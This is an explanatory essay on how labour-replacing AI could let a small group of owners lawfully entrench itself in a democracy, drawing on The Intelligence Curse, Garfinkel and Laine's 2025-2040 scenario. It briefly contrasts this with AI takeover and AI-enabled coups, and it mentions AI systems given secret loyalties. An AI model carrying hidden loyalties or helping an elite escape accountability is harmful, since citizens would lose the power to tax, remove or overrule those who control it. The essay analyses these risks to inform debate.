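# How AI Wealth Could Entrench an Elite Without a Coup: Scenarios, Evidence, Warning Signs and Remedies

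## What does it mean for an elite to become entrenched without a coup?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that a small group could end up running a rich democracy without breaking any of its laws. In their scenario, AI and robots take over nearly all paid work, the machines' owners receive the income, and the government comes to depend on those owners instead of its citizens for money. We can call this gradual entrenchment, meaning that a small group becomes unaccountable and hard to remove by lawfully gaining wealth and influence.

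In one scenario, set a few decades from now, such a country holds elections every four years, counts the votes honestly, and has judges who sometimes rule against ministers. Living standards rise every year because robots build houses cheaply and the state sends every household a monthly payment. Three companies own the data centres, and their taxes fund most of the budget, including the monthly payment. Their software also runs the tax office and the power grid. One party campaigns on doubling the companies' tax and wins. The companies say they would have to move their computing abroad, and the finance ministry, whose forecasts come from the companies' software, warns that the monthly payment would suffer. The new government appoints a committee. Four years later the other party wins and the tax is still the same, because voters can dismiss every minister without being able to change anything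 the three companies care about.

### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs. Drago and Laine call AI labour-replacing when it does the vast majority of tasks that now earn a wage better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human work on those tasks has almost no market value. An AI that matched a good accountant but cost twice the salary would not qualify. The definition also requires robots, because much paid work is physical.

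Capital means the things people build and use in production, such as factories, data centres and software, and the money that buys them. Drago and Laine's central economic claim is that AI lets capital replace labour in more and more kinds of work, so firms can buy computing where they once had to hire people. The owners of AI are the people and organisations that hold the companies, chips, models and robots that produce income from it.

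The labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, can collapse even while pay rises. Suppose a country's income is 100 and workers get 60 of it. If income grows tenfold, to 1,000, and the labour share drops to 10%, workers get 100, which is more than before, but the owners' income has gone from 40 to 900. People can therefore fall behind the owners without being poor, as in the country described at the opening.

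In economics, rent is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what it costs to supply. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. A rentier state gets most of its income from rents and little from taxing its citizens' work. The resource curse is the claim that rents from natural resources tend to make governments worse and less accountable. Drago and Laine apply this idea to AI with their "intelligence curse", the claim that powerful actors who live on AI income lose their incentive to invest in people.

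Accountability means that somebody else can demand reasons for what a ruler or a company does, and can punish or remove them if the reasons are bad. Formal power is what the law entitles someone to decide. Actual power is closer to the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist, a definition that Stead and Hobbs adapt from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A constitutional monarch who signs every bill has a lot of formal power and very little actual power, while the reverse is true of the three companies in the example.

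### Coups, AI takeovers and entrenched owners

People who worry about AI and power often have different scenarios in mind. In a sudden seizure, a small group deliberately takes control of a state quickly and by illegitimate means, with AI's help. The AI follows instructions, but the people giving them break the rules. In an AI takeover, the systems themselves end up in control, against the wishes of everyone, including the companies that built them. Gradual entrenchment can happen when AI systems do what their owners ask and everything the owners ask is legal.

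The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can leave another untouched. Perfectly obedient AI would remove the danger of an AI takeover but would, if anything, strengthen its owners. Laws and military safeguards against coups do little about a company that gains power legally. In a related scenario, called gradual disempowerment, the owners lose influence along with everybody else as institutions come to run on AI.

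These definitions don't separate every case cleanly. Stead and Hobbs sort some of the routes to power by speed. One laboratory or country might build up a lead in AI gradually, or rapidly if AI systems begin improving themselves. Or someone might gain control more or less at once, by hacking the systems, giving them secret loyalties or seizing them by force. But the speed of a route doesn't determine whether it is legal. A company could pull far ahead of its rivals in a few months without breaking a law, and an elected leader could spend ten years illegitimately dismantling the courts. Gradual entrenchment is both slow and lawful. It could still lead to a coup, since a group that has become very powerful by lawful means might later find one easy, though it might also find that it doesn't need one. Drago and Laine write of disempowerment that could be gradual or sudden.

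### What would count as entrenchment

A reasonable test of entrenchment is whether anyone outside the group can remove it, tax it or overrule it. Voters can remove a government in an election, but removing the unelected owners of a company means that a court breaks the company up, or the state buys it out or takes it over. Taxing the group means that a legislature sets a rate and the state collects the money. Overruling it means that a regulator or a judge forbids something and the group stops doing it.

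Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration more strictly. AI must enable one actor or a few to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order must be one that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". They suggest several ways the last condition could be met. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals, officials or board members a head of state or chief executive once needed. People could lose the leverage they had when others needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation in running the country. A lead in AI could compound until no rival can challenge it. Human regimes used to change as leaders died, but values built into AI systems could persist. And a society could become so dependent on the systems that it has no alternative to them. The gradual route to entrenchment relies mostly on the loss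 of leverage and on this dependence. Both appear in the opening scenario, where the state needs the companies for revenue and software and needs very little from its citizens.

Inequality alone does not make an elite entrenched. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the three richest men in the world hold over $1 trillion between them. Yet no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies. Such a world is extremely unequal, but a parliament can still raise a tax on its richest citizens and collect it. Conversely, a ruling party can be impossible to remove even if its members live modestly.

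Readers of this literature have confused the two from the beginning. Much of the discussion started with *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), which Rudolf Laine published under the pen name L Rudolf L. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summed up the essay's conclusion as eternal, stagnant wealth inequality. But Laine later added a note saying he had mainly meant to argue that labour-replacing AI reduces society's incentives to care about humans while making existing powers more effective and more entrenched.

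The endings that Drago and Laine sketch show where the line falls. In their best case the world resembles a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway. Everyone lives very well, but a person who starts without much capital has no chance of affecting anything beyond their own social circle. They regard that as a real loss, and it is one. It isn't necessarily entrenchment, though. If parliament can still vote to take a larger part of the AI income and get it, then the owners are rich, and their grandchildren probably will be too, but they remain answerable. In a worse case AI trillionaires hold nearly unlimited power, and a permanent aristocracy descends from whoever had capital when labour-replacing AI arrived. That plainly does qualify. (In the worst case of all, humanity dies out.)

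The test is hard to apply because only an attempt can settle it. If a legislature never tries to tax the owners, outsiders can't tell whether it is unable to or its voters are content with things as they are. One failed attempt doesn't prove much either, since governments already drop taxes when large employers threaten to leave. The evidence would be convincing if different parties with solid majorities tried different measures over many years and none took effect, but by then it might be too late to act on it.

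### What a scenario can and cannot show

Nobody has observed the full process, so much of the writing about it consists of scenarios of how events could unfold. A scenario lays out a chain of causes specific enough to criticise, unlike a general warning that AI will concentrate power. In Drago and Laine's scenario, briefly, companies stop hiring junior staff and then replace senior staff, and wages collapse. Governments come to live on taxes from AI companies and stop spending on schools and welfare, which no longer bring in revenue. Citizens without jobs or money cannot make them start again. A labour economist can check the first link against hiring data, and a political scientist can check whether governments with oil money neglect schools.

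Adding details to a scenario usually makes it less likely. Suppose each of those six steps has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Four more details at the same odds, say a particular company, a date, a recession and a court ruling, would lower it to about 11%. Yet the longer version will usually feel more believable, because it reads like something that happened. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A forecast, by contrast, can be a single claim with a date and a probability. Drago and Laine quote one from Matthew Barnett, who guesses that there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance of human wages crashing below subsistence level before 2045. By then, we will know whether they did.

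Critics of scenarios sometimes make the opposite mistake. They conclude that an outcome is unlikely because one story leading to it is unlikely, but other stories can lead to the same outcome. Ten mutually exclusive stories with a 3% chance each would together give it a 30% chance.

Scenarios are probably weakest on how people would respond. The author decides whether voters organise, strike or do nothing, and the plot often depends on that decision. Many authors also hope their scenarios won't come true. Drago and Laine reject the view that the path they describe is inevitable, and they wrote about it to change it. If that path never comes about, the argument may have been mistaken, or people may have acted on the warning.

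### The writings so far

The discussion in its present form dates from the end of 2024. Laine's essay on capital appeared on 28 December 2024, and the Astral Codex Ten reply followed soon after. In April 2025 Drago and Laine published *The Intelligence Curse*, which includes a modified version of that essay and a chapter defining the curse. *The Intelligence Curse* links to earlier work on AI-enabled coups and on gradual disempowerment. Hadshar published the 80,000 Hours profile, also in April 2025, and updated it in December. Stead and Hobbs's 2026 framework cites chip sales from the first quarter of that year and treats a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning shot.

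### How much paid work AI can do now

All of these writings assume AI that can do nearly every job, and the Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how far off such AI is. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects that human professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, received the same brief and files. Three human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best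 score at 15.8%. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November 2026. The benchmark table in its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new Fable model 41.3%, about twice the 20.8% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the early rise. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 and 24 hours, and had a second AI criticise each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. An employer could do the same, so the higher score is fair, but $150 is not far below the $200 that a human charged for the median project. The index also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out physical labour, teamwork, anything that involves talking to the client, and work whose results take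 a long time to judge. A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, and Mazeika and colleagues caution that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work. Labour-replacing AI would also have to do most of that work, including nursing and plumbing, for less than people charge.

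## Why would states stop needing their citizens?

Governments depend on ordinary people for taxes, soldiers and staff. The intelligence curse would begin once labour-replacing AI ended most of that dependence. Reconstructed in its strongest form, Drago and Laine's argument has seven premises.

1. Firms replace their staff with AI, beginning with the most junior, because a firm that doesn't will lose to competitors that do.
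2. Anyone with enough money can then buy any amount of talent, since copying an AI is much easier than finding a gifted person.
3. People without capital lose the routes by which outsiders used to gain wealth and power.
4. Capital stays in the same hands, because in the past only catastrophes have made wealth much more equal.
5. Rulers invest in ordinary people for the return, or because those people can affect their hold on power.
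6. Labour-replacing AI weakens both of these reasons.
7. A government that keeps investing in its people out of goodwill falls behind rival states that don't.

If all seven premises hold, the people who own capital and run the state when AI replaces labour will probably keep their position, and everyone else will lose the means to remove them. The last three premises do most to explain why a state would stop needing its citizens. Someone who thinks clever outsiders will always find a way up can reject the third and still worry that governments will neglect everyone else.

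### Replacing staff from the bottom up

Laptops made analysts more productive in the 2000s but couldn't replace them. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that could replace a firm's junior employees. It finishes any task 20% faster and 10% better than they do, and doing one employee's work costs $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Few managers would fire all their junior staff as soon as the system was released, since it would still have faults and mass layoffs look bad, but they could more easily stop hiring. Big white-collar firms have to recruit new junior staff every year as people leave or are promoted, so a hiring freeze shrinks the firm without anyone losing a job.

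Drago and Laine describe a six-stage process they call pyramid replacement. Firms first hire fewer graduates, and then none. They use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to lay off their most junior remaining staff, while the managers who stay supervise more AIs than people. Better systems then take over nearly all the other roles, until only the top executives remain. In the last stage, the boards of a few companies decide that AI runs the business better than the executives do, and employ nobody.

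They consider the last stage the most speculative. They think that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years, and that regulation, unions, sceptical investors or weak competition could slow the whole process. They also expect it to be uneven, with a separate pyramid for each department. So far, the evidence fits this uneven pattern better than a steady climb from bottom to top. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of competing firms, lists customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies as areas where AI is already displacing workers. This list is by type of work rather than rank, and an engineer who loses a job when one colleague with AI tools replaces a team may be fairly senior.

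The argument that states would stop needing their citizens depends on nearly everyone's work losing its market value, and hardly at all on which jobs go first. Showing that AI could replace office workers isn't enough to establish this. Drago and Laine expect manual work to go later, as robots improve.

### Money, talent and outsiders

A rich person today can easily buy a factory but has trouble hiring brilliant people. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Drago and Laine blame the difficulty of hiring. Talented people are scarce, it often takes talent to recognise them, and they tend to care about things other than money. AI removes these obstacles. Once one AI system turns out to be an excellent researcher, anybody who can pay for the chips can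 run a thousand copies that will work even on dull problems.

Every rich firm could copy the same star researcher, so talent would no longer give any of them an edge, and the firm with more chips would usually win. Drago and Laine conclude that whoever has significant capital at the start gets a permanent advantage. "Permanent" seems too strong for any particular owner, since rich firms could still ruin one another and heirs could still make bad bets. The argument gives more support to the idea that outsiders couldn't join the wealthy class than to the idea that the ranking within it would stay fixed.

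People outside that class can currently found companies more easily because AI tools let a small team do more. Later, a venture capital fund could skip the founders and pay for hundreds of start-ups run by AI. Drago and Laine think human achievement in the hard sciences may end within a few years. Thinkers like Keynes and Hayek owed some of their influence to the rarity of genius, and their successors would have to compete with a huge number of ideologies written by AI. Politics might be among the least affected routes, because most people will probably want human politicians and because politicians set the rules.

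This exception matters more than Drago and Laine suggest. If a poor outsider can still win an election and tax the rich, the loss of every other route doesn't entrench anyone. So the argument holds only if winning office also changes very little, as in the country whose three AI companies fund the budget.

The fourth premise rests on *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality. According to Drago and Laine, it concludes that all large reductions in inequality came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and that conscious political choice has basically never been enough. They add that during a race to exploit AI, every country will be trying to attract the owners of capital, so redistribution is unlikely to be a top priority anywhere. They allow for one exception, a new political movement that AI somehow helps, perhaps because people without jobs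 would have all day to spend on politics.

Scheidel's pattern is a good reason to doubt that ordinary legislation will make wealth close to equal, but it is weaker evidence about whether a parliament could still tax or overrule the owners.

### What rulers get from their citizens

Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the organisation's hold on power. A state funded by taxes on work gains when its citizens become more productive, so it has a selfish reason to build schools and roads, keep its courts reliable and pay for a safety net that lets people take risks. Companies behave similarly. Silicon Valley firms offered programmers free meals and did their laundry because programmers were scarce. Oil states offer some evidence of what happens when the money comes from somewhere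 else, although their record is mixed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power, adds some less obvious ways that states depend on their citizens. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the ruler. Tax collection works because most people pay without much coercion. Officials and judges have some discretion in how they apply the rules. Automated security forces would remove the risk of refusal, and a state with good enough surveillance might be able to stop a protest before it started.

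*Is Democracy a Fad?*, a 2021 essay by Ben Garfinkel, made an early version of this argument. It builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of why elites accepted democracy. In a farming economy the rich own land, which a popular government can seize and divide. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gain from public schools because they need skilled workers. And they have more to fear from crowds in cities, armed conscripts and strikes that disrupt long supply chains. So democracy threatened industrial elites less than it threatened landlords, and blocking it was riskier for them. Garfinkel argues that full automation would reverse this. Strikes and draft resistance would become pointless, machines could suppress a revolt, and educating the public would no longer make the rich richer.

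Garfinkel also expects more demands for radical redistribution, since wealth would no longer look earned and dividing it up would do less damage to production. Drago and Laine expect redistribution to stay low on the agenda. The disagreement affects what the elite would do. If voters are about to demand most of its wealth, the elite has a strong motive to attack elections openly. If they aren't, it can leave elections alone, and its entrenchment would be much quieter.

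### A worked example

Invented figures can show how the two reasons for investing in people combine. Suppose that schooling a child costs the state $150,000 and adds $600,000 to the child's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $180,000, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue gains $30,000. Now suppose that AI cuts the increase in earnings to $200,000. The state then gets back only $60,000, so it loses $90,000 on each child.

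The ruler might still pay, to win the parents' votes or keep order in the streets. Call the value of this to the ruler V, the cost of schooling C, the gain in earnings G and the tax rate t. A self-interested ruler pays for the school if

tG + V ≥ C

which means that V has to be at least C − tG.

| | Gain in earnings | Extra tax at 30% | Votes and order must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $600,000 | $180,000 | nothing |
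| AI does much of the work | $200,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Schooling adds nothing to earnings | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |

In the middle row, the ruler of a country with a million children in each year group must value votes and order at $90 billion per year group. Schools stop paying for themselves once the gain in earnings falls below $500,000, which is only one-sixth less than the original figure.

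The state might still keep the schools open. Governments pay pensions to people who will never return the money in taxes, partly because pensioners vote. If AI had multiplied the state's revenue by ten, it could also afford $90,000 per child much more easily. In the middle row, schooling still costs $150,000 and creates $200,000 of earnings, so the country as a whole gains even though the treasury loses.

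The intelligence curse therefore arises only if the ruler stops needing people's votes and obedience as well as the tax revenue from their work. V could fall close to zero in a dictatorship with automated police, but it could easily rise in a democracy with real elections, because voters who have lost their jobs will care more about what the state provides.

Drago and Laine use similar reasoning against the objection that some jobs will always go to humans. They agree that most parents would want a human teacher, but argue that nobody would have an incentive to fund the school. That is true if V is small, but a government still has an incentive to fund schools if parents can vote it out for cutting them.

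### Why a well-meaning government might go along

Some governments would want to look after their people regardless of the return. Drago and Laine think competition between states would gradually weaken that commitment. They rely on *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues in International Studies Quarterly (2024). In its model, each possible kind of society has a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness, and only those that compete well enough survive. A new technology makes new kinds of society possible. People may be able to build a better one than they have now, but it won't last if the most competitive new societies treat people badly.

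Suppose, using made-up scores, that today's best surviving society scores 6 for welfare and 5 for competitiveness. A new technology makes two other societies possible, one scoring 9 for welfare and 5 for competitiveness, the other 3 and 8. Everyone would rather live in the first. But once a neighbour adopts the second, a score of 5 for competitiveness is no longer enough to survive, so welfare falls from 6 to 3, even though the technology could have raised it to 9.

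New technologies have sometimes concentrated power and sometimes spread it. Bronze weapons were effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. On this view, industrialisation also happened to spread power, because the strongest states turned out to be those with educated and fairly free citizens. Drago and Laine worry that AI will concentrate power, as bronze did.

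Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a related argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A new technology only makes new ways of living possible, he argued, and military and economic competition then pushes societies to adopt them. In his main example, as he tells it, Japan's Tokugawa rulers paid gunsmiths to stop making guns, and the country forgot how to make them. This lasted about 200 years, until Commodore Perry arrived in 1853 with American steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within a few decades, Japan had remade itself along Western industrial lines.

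Japan did give in, but only after holding out for two centuries, and as the interviewer pointed out, the sea gave it protection that a country on the steppes would have lacked. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) also links conflict to bad government. In its theoretical model, conflict between societies tends to end with one dominant state when outsiders have little influence. In a simple example, that state taxes too much, overpays its officials and leaves its people worse off. The harm comes from the state that wins the competition, whereas in Drago and Laine's argument it comes from states having to keep up with their rivals.

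The competitive pressure AI would put on a state that spends generously on its citizens depends on how much that spending slows growth. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one reinvests all its AI income and grows by 30% a year, while the other spends some on its citizens and grows by 25%. After ten years the generous country has about two-thirds of its rival's output, and after thirty years less than a third. A state with nuclear weapons might tolerate the first gap without much danger, but the second would worry almost any state. The competition premise therefore looks fairly strong over several decades, if AI growth is that fast and no agreement restrains the competition, but much weaker over one or two electoral terms.

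Drago and Laine consider three ways to avoid this outcome. Great abundance would cushion people, but Drago and Laine see no natural limit to competition or greed. A single power could end the competition by dominating the world, but nobody could do anything about it if it turned out to be corrupt. AI might also help states cooperate in ways they can't now. Drago and Laine would welcome that, but they expect labour-replacing AI to arrive first.

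### The best, worse and worst outcomes

Drago and Laine's three endings depend on different parts of the argument. One of them, a richer and more static version of Norway, needs only the premises about talent, outsiders and capital. People there explain someone's importance by mentioning an uncle who once worked at OpenAI, as a feudal family might mention an ancestor's battle. Even this world could be very unfair between countries, because governments would find it hard to extend a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) to foreigners and would have less reason to admit immigrants once nobody needed their work.

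A permanent aristocracy also requires rulers who no longer need anyone's consent. Drago and Laine suspect that the underclass would accept this arrangement, as most of the feudal underclass accepted theirs even without superhumanly persuasive AI.

In their account, extinction could come from a long, slow process in which money and power keep favouring AI over human prosperity. Competition would have to continue for a very long time with nobody able to stop it, including the owners, who would die too. Extinction is the end point of gradual disempowerment, and the argument that an elite could become entrenched doesn't depend on it.

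### Incentives against culture and institutions

The argument also assumes that incentives eventually override culture and institutions. This premise isn't in the list, and it is one of the two weakest. A democracy might keep its schools, welfare state and independent courts because people believe in them, long after they stop being economically useful. Garfinkel concedes that the theory behind *Is Democracy a Fad?* leaves out cultural factors that are obviously important, and that many historical cases don't fit it.

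Drago and Laine accept that an incentive doesn't guarantee an outcome and that institutions are slow to change, but they argue that incentives have still shaped societies in the long run. Besides oil states, they cite historian Ian Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Almost all farming societies became rigidly hierarchical and patriarchal, unlike the foragers before them, and industrial societies then moved towards educated workforces and freer citizens. Drago and Laine say the Enlightenment mattered too, but that liberal ideas spread much further because they also made states stronger.

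This is decent evidence for a pull over centuries, but not for a short timetable. In the first version of the essay, since replaced, Drago expected the outcome to be settled within one to five years of labour-replacing AI becoming widely available. A constitution that only delays the process by fifty years has failed in Morris's terms, but it has given two generations of voters a chance to respond. But farming spread slowly and AI may not, so inertia could delay the change for less time than it used to. I don't think we can settle this from history, because none of the earlier transitions happened in rich democracies whose citizens could see them coming.

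### An economy without ordinary consumers

The other weak premise is that an economy can run without ordinary customers. The objection is that if firms replace all their workers, nobody will be able to buy what they make, so the firms will either stop before that point or go bankrupt.

Drago and Laine argue that production would follow the goals of whoever still has money. States want territory and security, companies want to enrich their owners, and a billionaire may want to colonise Mars or enjoy life. Firms would need the public as consumers only for a short time. After that, cafe chains would decline while landlords and energy companies did better than ever. Eventually, much of the economy could consist of companies, states and AI systems trading with one another.

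They are right as a matter of accounting, because when wages fall and output doesn't, the income goes to someone else, who can spend or invest it. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that as everyone else's share of spending shrank, goods that use a lot of resources would become more expensive and some necessities might become effectively unavailable to them, even while AI entertainment stayed cheap.

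The transition is harder to dismiss, because rich people's spending might not replace mass consumption quickly enough to prevent a slump. Firms that sell to the public would suffer first, but fear of losing customers may not stop any one of them from automating. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 similar firms, and replacing a worker saves a firm $5,000 a year. The worker then spends less, which costs the 100 firms a total of $8,000 in profit, or $80 each. The firm that replaced the worker gains $4,920, but the firms together lose $3,000. *The AI Layoff Trap* reaches a similar result in a formal model, where competing firms automate more than even a planner who ignored workers' welfare would choose.

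So the objection fails as a prediction about individual firms, but it does identify owners with a selfish reason to keep the public solvent. Supermarkets, consumer banks and phone makers might well lobby for a universal basic income, which would protect living standards for as long as those businesses mattered. It would do less for people's political power, because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, a government that hands out AI wealth to citizens who no longer fund it gains leverage over them. The government would decide how much money they got, even if they could spend it as they liked.

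## What happens in a scenario that runs from 2025 to 2040?

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of how people might lose control of the state. Rudolf Laine first published the scenario in three parts on his blog, No Set Gauge. Much of it is about robots, physics and internet culture, but it also follows the intelligence curse year by year, so readers can look for the points at which ordinary people can no longer remove, tax or overrule whoever is in charge.

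Laine makes two large assumptions. The first is that AI systems do what their owners want, because researchers learn by 2027 how to make a model accept changes to its goals. The second is that AI takes more than a decade to transform the economy, because experiments, factories and regulators slow down even very clever systems. He also chose to guess at specific names and dates rather than stay general, so it makes more sense to ask whether each step would follow from the one before than whether every detail is right.

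### Hiring, censorship and birth rates, 2025 to 2029

Young programmers lose out first. In 2026 companies more or less stop hiring software engineers. They rarely fire the ones they have, because some managers don't understand code and are afraid of breaking it, while others understand it but like having big teams. Other offices hire fewer junior staff too. The people hurt are young, well educated, few in number and unlikely to vote, so politicians can ignore them.

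Chinese citizens lose much more in these years. By 2026 AI can censor messages instantly, and most Communist Party members have to attend weekly sessions with a "Xi Jinping Thought" AI tutor. The party feels safer at home, so it focuses less on the consumer economy and more on its military. By 2028 software checks almost every digital message in the country, and organising a protest online has become practically impossible. China also sells the system to North Korea and Equatorial Guinea, which become more dependent on Beijing because it could switch the censorship off or change what it lets through. Russia builds its own system to avoid that dependence.

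In democracies, governments worried about falling birth rates try to stop people from spending their lives with AI companions, and South Korea bans personalised ones in 2027. But the more far-sighted politicians privately start to realise that the birth rate may soon stop mattering, because the national interest can survive a population collapse once AI runs the economy. Laine sees this as the point when the intelligence curse starts to set in. No law changes and no citizen loses a right, so the shift is hard to detect and nearly impossible to vote against.

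At about the same time, outsiders lose the chance to rise by starting a company. By late 2027, AI can do in a minute or two, for a dollar, what took an excellent engineer a day in 2020. The typical founder is now a rich person or a tech company department that starts a hundred AI-run ventures and keeps the few that work. Spending $100,000 a year this way earns somewhat more than investing it in the stock market. Anyone with a better idea soon has a hundred competitors with more computing power.

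The power to tax first fails in 2028. The EU passes a law that makes companies and governments keep humans involved in many tasks, and some politicians also want to tax AI to help human workers compete. Technocrats narrowly defeat the tax by arguing that nobody will want to do business where AI costs more. No company has to make that argument itself by threatening to move its data centres abroad. Laine writes that the technocrats stop the tax "for now". It never comes back in the story, though he gives no reason why it couldn't.

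### Offices where people approve what AI has decided

By about 2030 most office workers in rich countries supervise AI systems, at least on paper. They hold a team meeting, check the AIs' progress, talk to their manager, and approve the decisions that the law or a contract requires a human to approve. This takes a few hours. Many feel quietly guilty about working so little, and they fill the rest of the day with office chat and their phones.

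Firms could manage without most of these people but find it risky to sack them. A sacked employee may turn out to have known something essential, and mass layoffs attract online mobs and politicians. So companies keep their staff and don't replace those who retire. In Drago and Laine's account of how firms automate, a hiring freeze comes early and layoffs follow. In this scenario the freeze lasts for years, which protects people who already have jobs but hurts those looking for their first.

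Scott Alexander found this the most interesting part of the scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2025* (2025), he compares the jobs to the "hereditary fiefdoms" of American dockworkers and describes safety as a pretext for rules meant to keep people employed. Some politicians in the scenario would agree with him. In the American debate of 2028, the smarter defenders of such rules admit that people will only rubber-stamp what AI has done, but see the rules as a way to pay people until the country can afford a universal basic income.

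The rules provide an income but do little for accountability, because someone who approves a decision without understanding it has no grounds for refusing. An angry citizen can still find an official whose name is on the form, but the official can't explain the decision and probably couldn't have made a different one. Companies admit off the record that humans aren't really in the loop. By this stage, governments often require AI systems to check that the people who are supposed to monitor AI are doing so.

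The state also stops needing people to defend it. Around 2030, American war plans provide for AI systems to replace any defence staff and chief executives of critical industries who die in a pandemic or a nuclear attack. Officials in both superpowers worry less about engineered pandemics, since the army and the economy would keep going even if most of the population died. China is automating most of its military so that unrest among human soldiers can't threaten the party. These plans matter more than anything that happens in the offices, because a government that could survive the death of most of its citizens doesn't need to fear that they will refuse to serve.

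### The 2033 law on robot businesses

By 2032 robots are starting to take manual jobs. About a hundred thousand Americans lose their jobs directly to robots in the months before the presidential election. The Democrats offer retraining and more jobs in government, education and law, but many manual workers don't want ceremonial positions in a bureaucracy whose culture they dislike. The Republicans narrowly keep the White House, and in 2033 they pass the Promoting Robot Ownership and Small-business Prosperity through Economic Restructuring Act, or PROSPER Act.

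Under this law, robot companies can't sell household services directly to the public, much as American carmakers often have to sell through dealers. Ordinary citizens can apply for loans to start robot businesses. Each business needs a licence and can operate in only one territory, usually a state legislative district of 30,000 to 150,000 people. In Laine's example, Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, uses a government loan to buy ten plumbing robots. The robots mend the pipes, and an AI does the planning and the accounts. Smith does very little, but he counts as a small-business owner rather than a welfare recipient.

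Everyone else can offer the same robots as Smith, so if many people in Prescott hold licences, competition drives their profits to zero. A licence is valuable only if few others have one, so those with the most money and the best connections try to stop local officials from granting more. In some districts, the leader of an AI-powered personality cult announces who deserves a licence. Competition law usually keeps at least two businesses going in each territory, but the income still ends up with a few families. Ambitious people try to marry into these families, who also hold the property, the shares and the comfortable office jobs.

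An invented example shows why voters might not stop this. Suppose a district has 24,000 households, and weak competition makes each of them pay $500 a year more than the services cost to provide. That comes to $12 million a year, or $6 million for each of two licence holders. A household might not go to a council meeting over $500, but each licence holder can afford a lawyer, a publicist and a donation to every candidate.

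This is the most plausible step in the story, partly because it needs no new technology of persuasion or control, and industries have often turned licensing rules to their own advantage. It also seems the easiest to resist. The United States has several thousand state legislative districts, and some would surely auction the licences every few years or give every resident a share of the profits. Their neighbours could then see the difference in their bills. Laine's outcome requires nearly every district to fail to do either, or the licence holders to block the idea everywhere before it spreads.

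The voters' party won, and the law they had voted for passed and took effect. They lost control afterwards, in local licensing offices. The 2032 election is the last one Laine describes.

### What the powerful still do for everyone else

A national elite of leading politicians, billionaires and senior government advisers ranks above the licence holders. On average they still feel some duty towards people below them, but this weakens in the late 2030s as they start to feel that their position no longer depends on the public. They focus mostly on competing with one another for status, and they agree that the country has to beat China. By 2034 the American military can field millions of robot soldiers and hundreds of millions of small drones.

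When a reader suggested that idealists in key positions on AI had saved people from something worse, Laine gave more credit to the elite's self-image. American leaders see themselves as freedom-loving and Chinese leaders see themselves as civilised, and both try to act accordingly. As a precedent, he cited Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital*, which he summarised as arguing that early opposition to slavery in Britain owed more to Britons' belief that they were a uniquely free people than to concern for the welfare of slaves. That may well be right about the 1700s, but people who rely on their rulers' self-image have no way of complaining when it changes, and in Laine's own story the sense of duty is fading within a few years.

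American public opinion still has some influence in 2036. Atrocities in Venezuela cause an outcry, advisers tell the president that toppling the regime would take the press of a button, and the president has it done. Several other governments fall soon afterwards. But this requires almost no sacrifice from the American elite. After 2033, the public never gets anything in the story that the elite would mind giving up.

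By 2036 practically everyone in the EU lives on some kind of state payment. Interest groups have each fought for their own privileges and opposed a single basic income, so the payments come through a patronage network too complicated for any human to understand without AI. People receive just enough to get by in exchange for taking part in elaborate bureaucracies and cultural rituals. A party could promise to raise a basic income because it is one number, but people whose payments depend on many special arrangements can't easily tell who set them or whether a neighbour gets more. They also have little reason to join a campaign with people on different terms.

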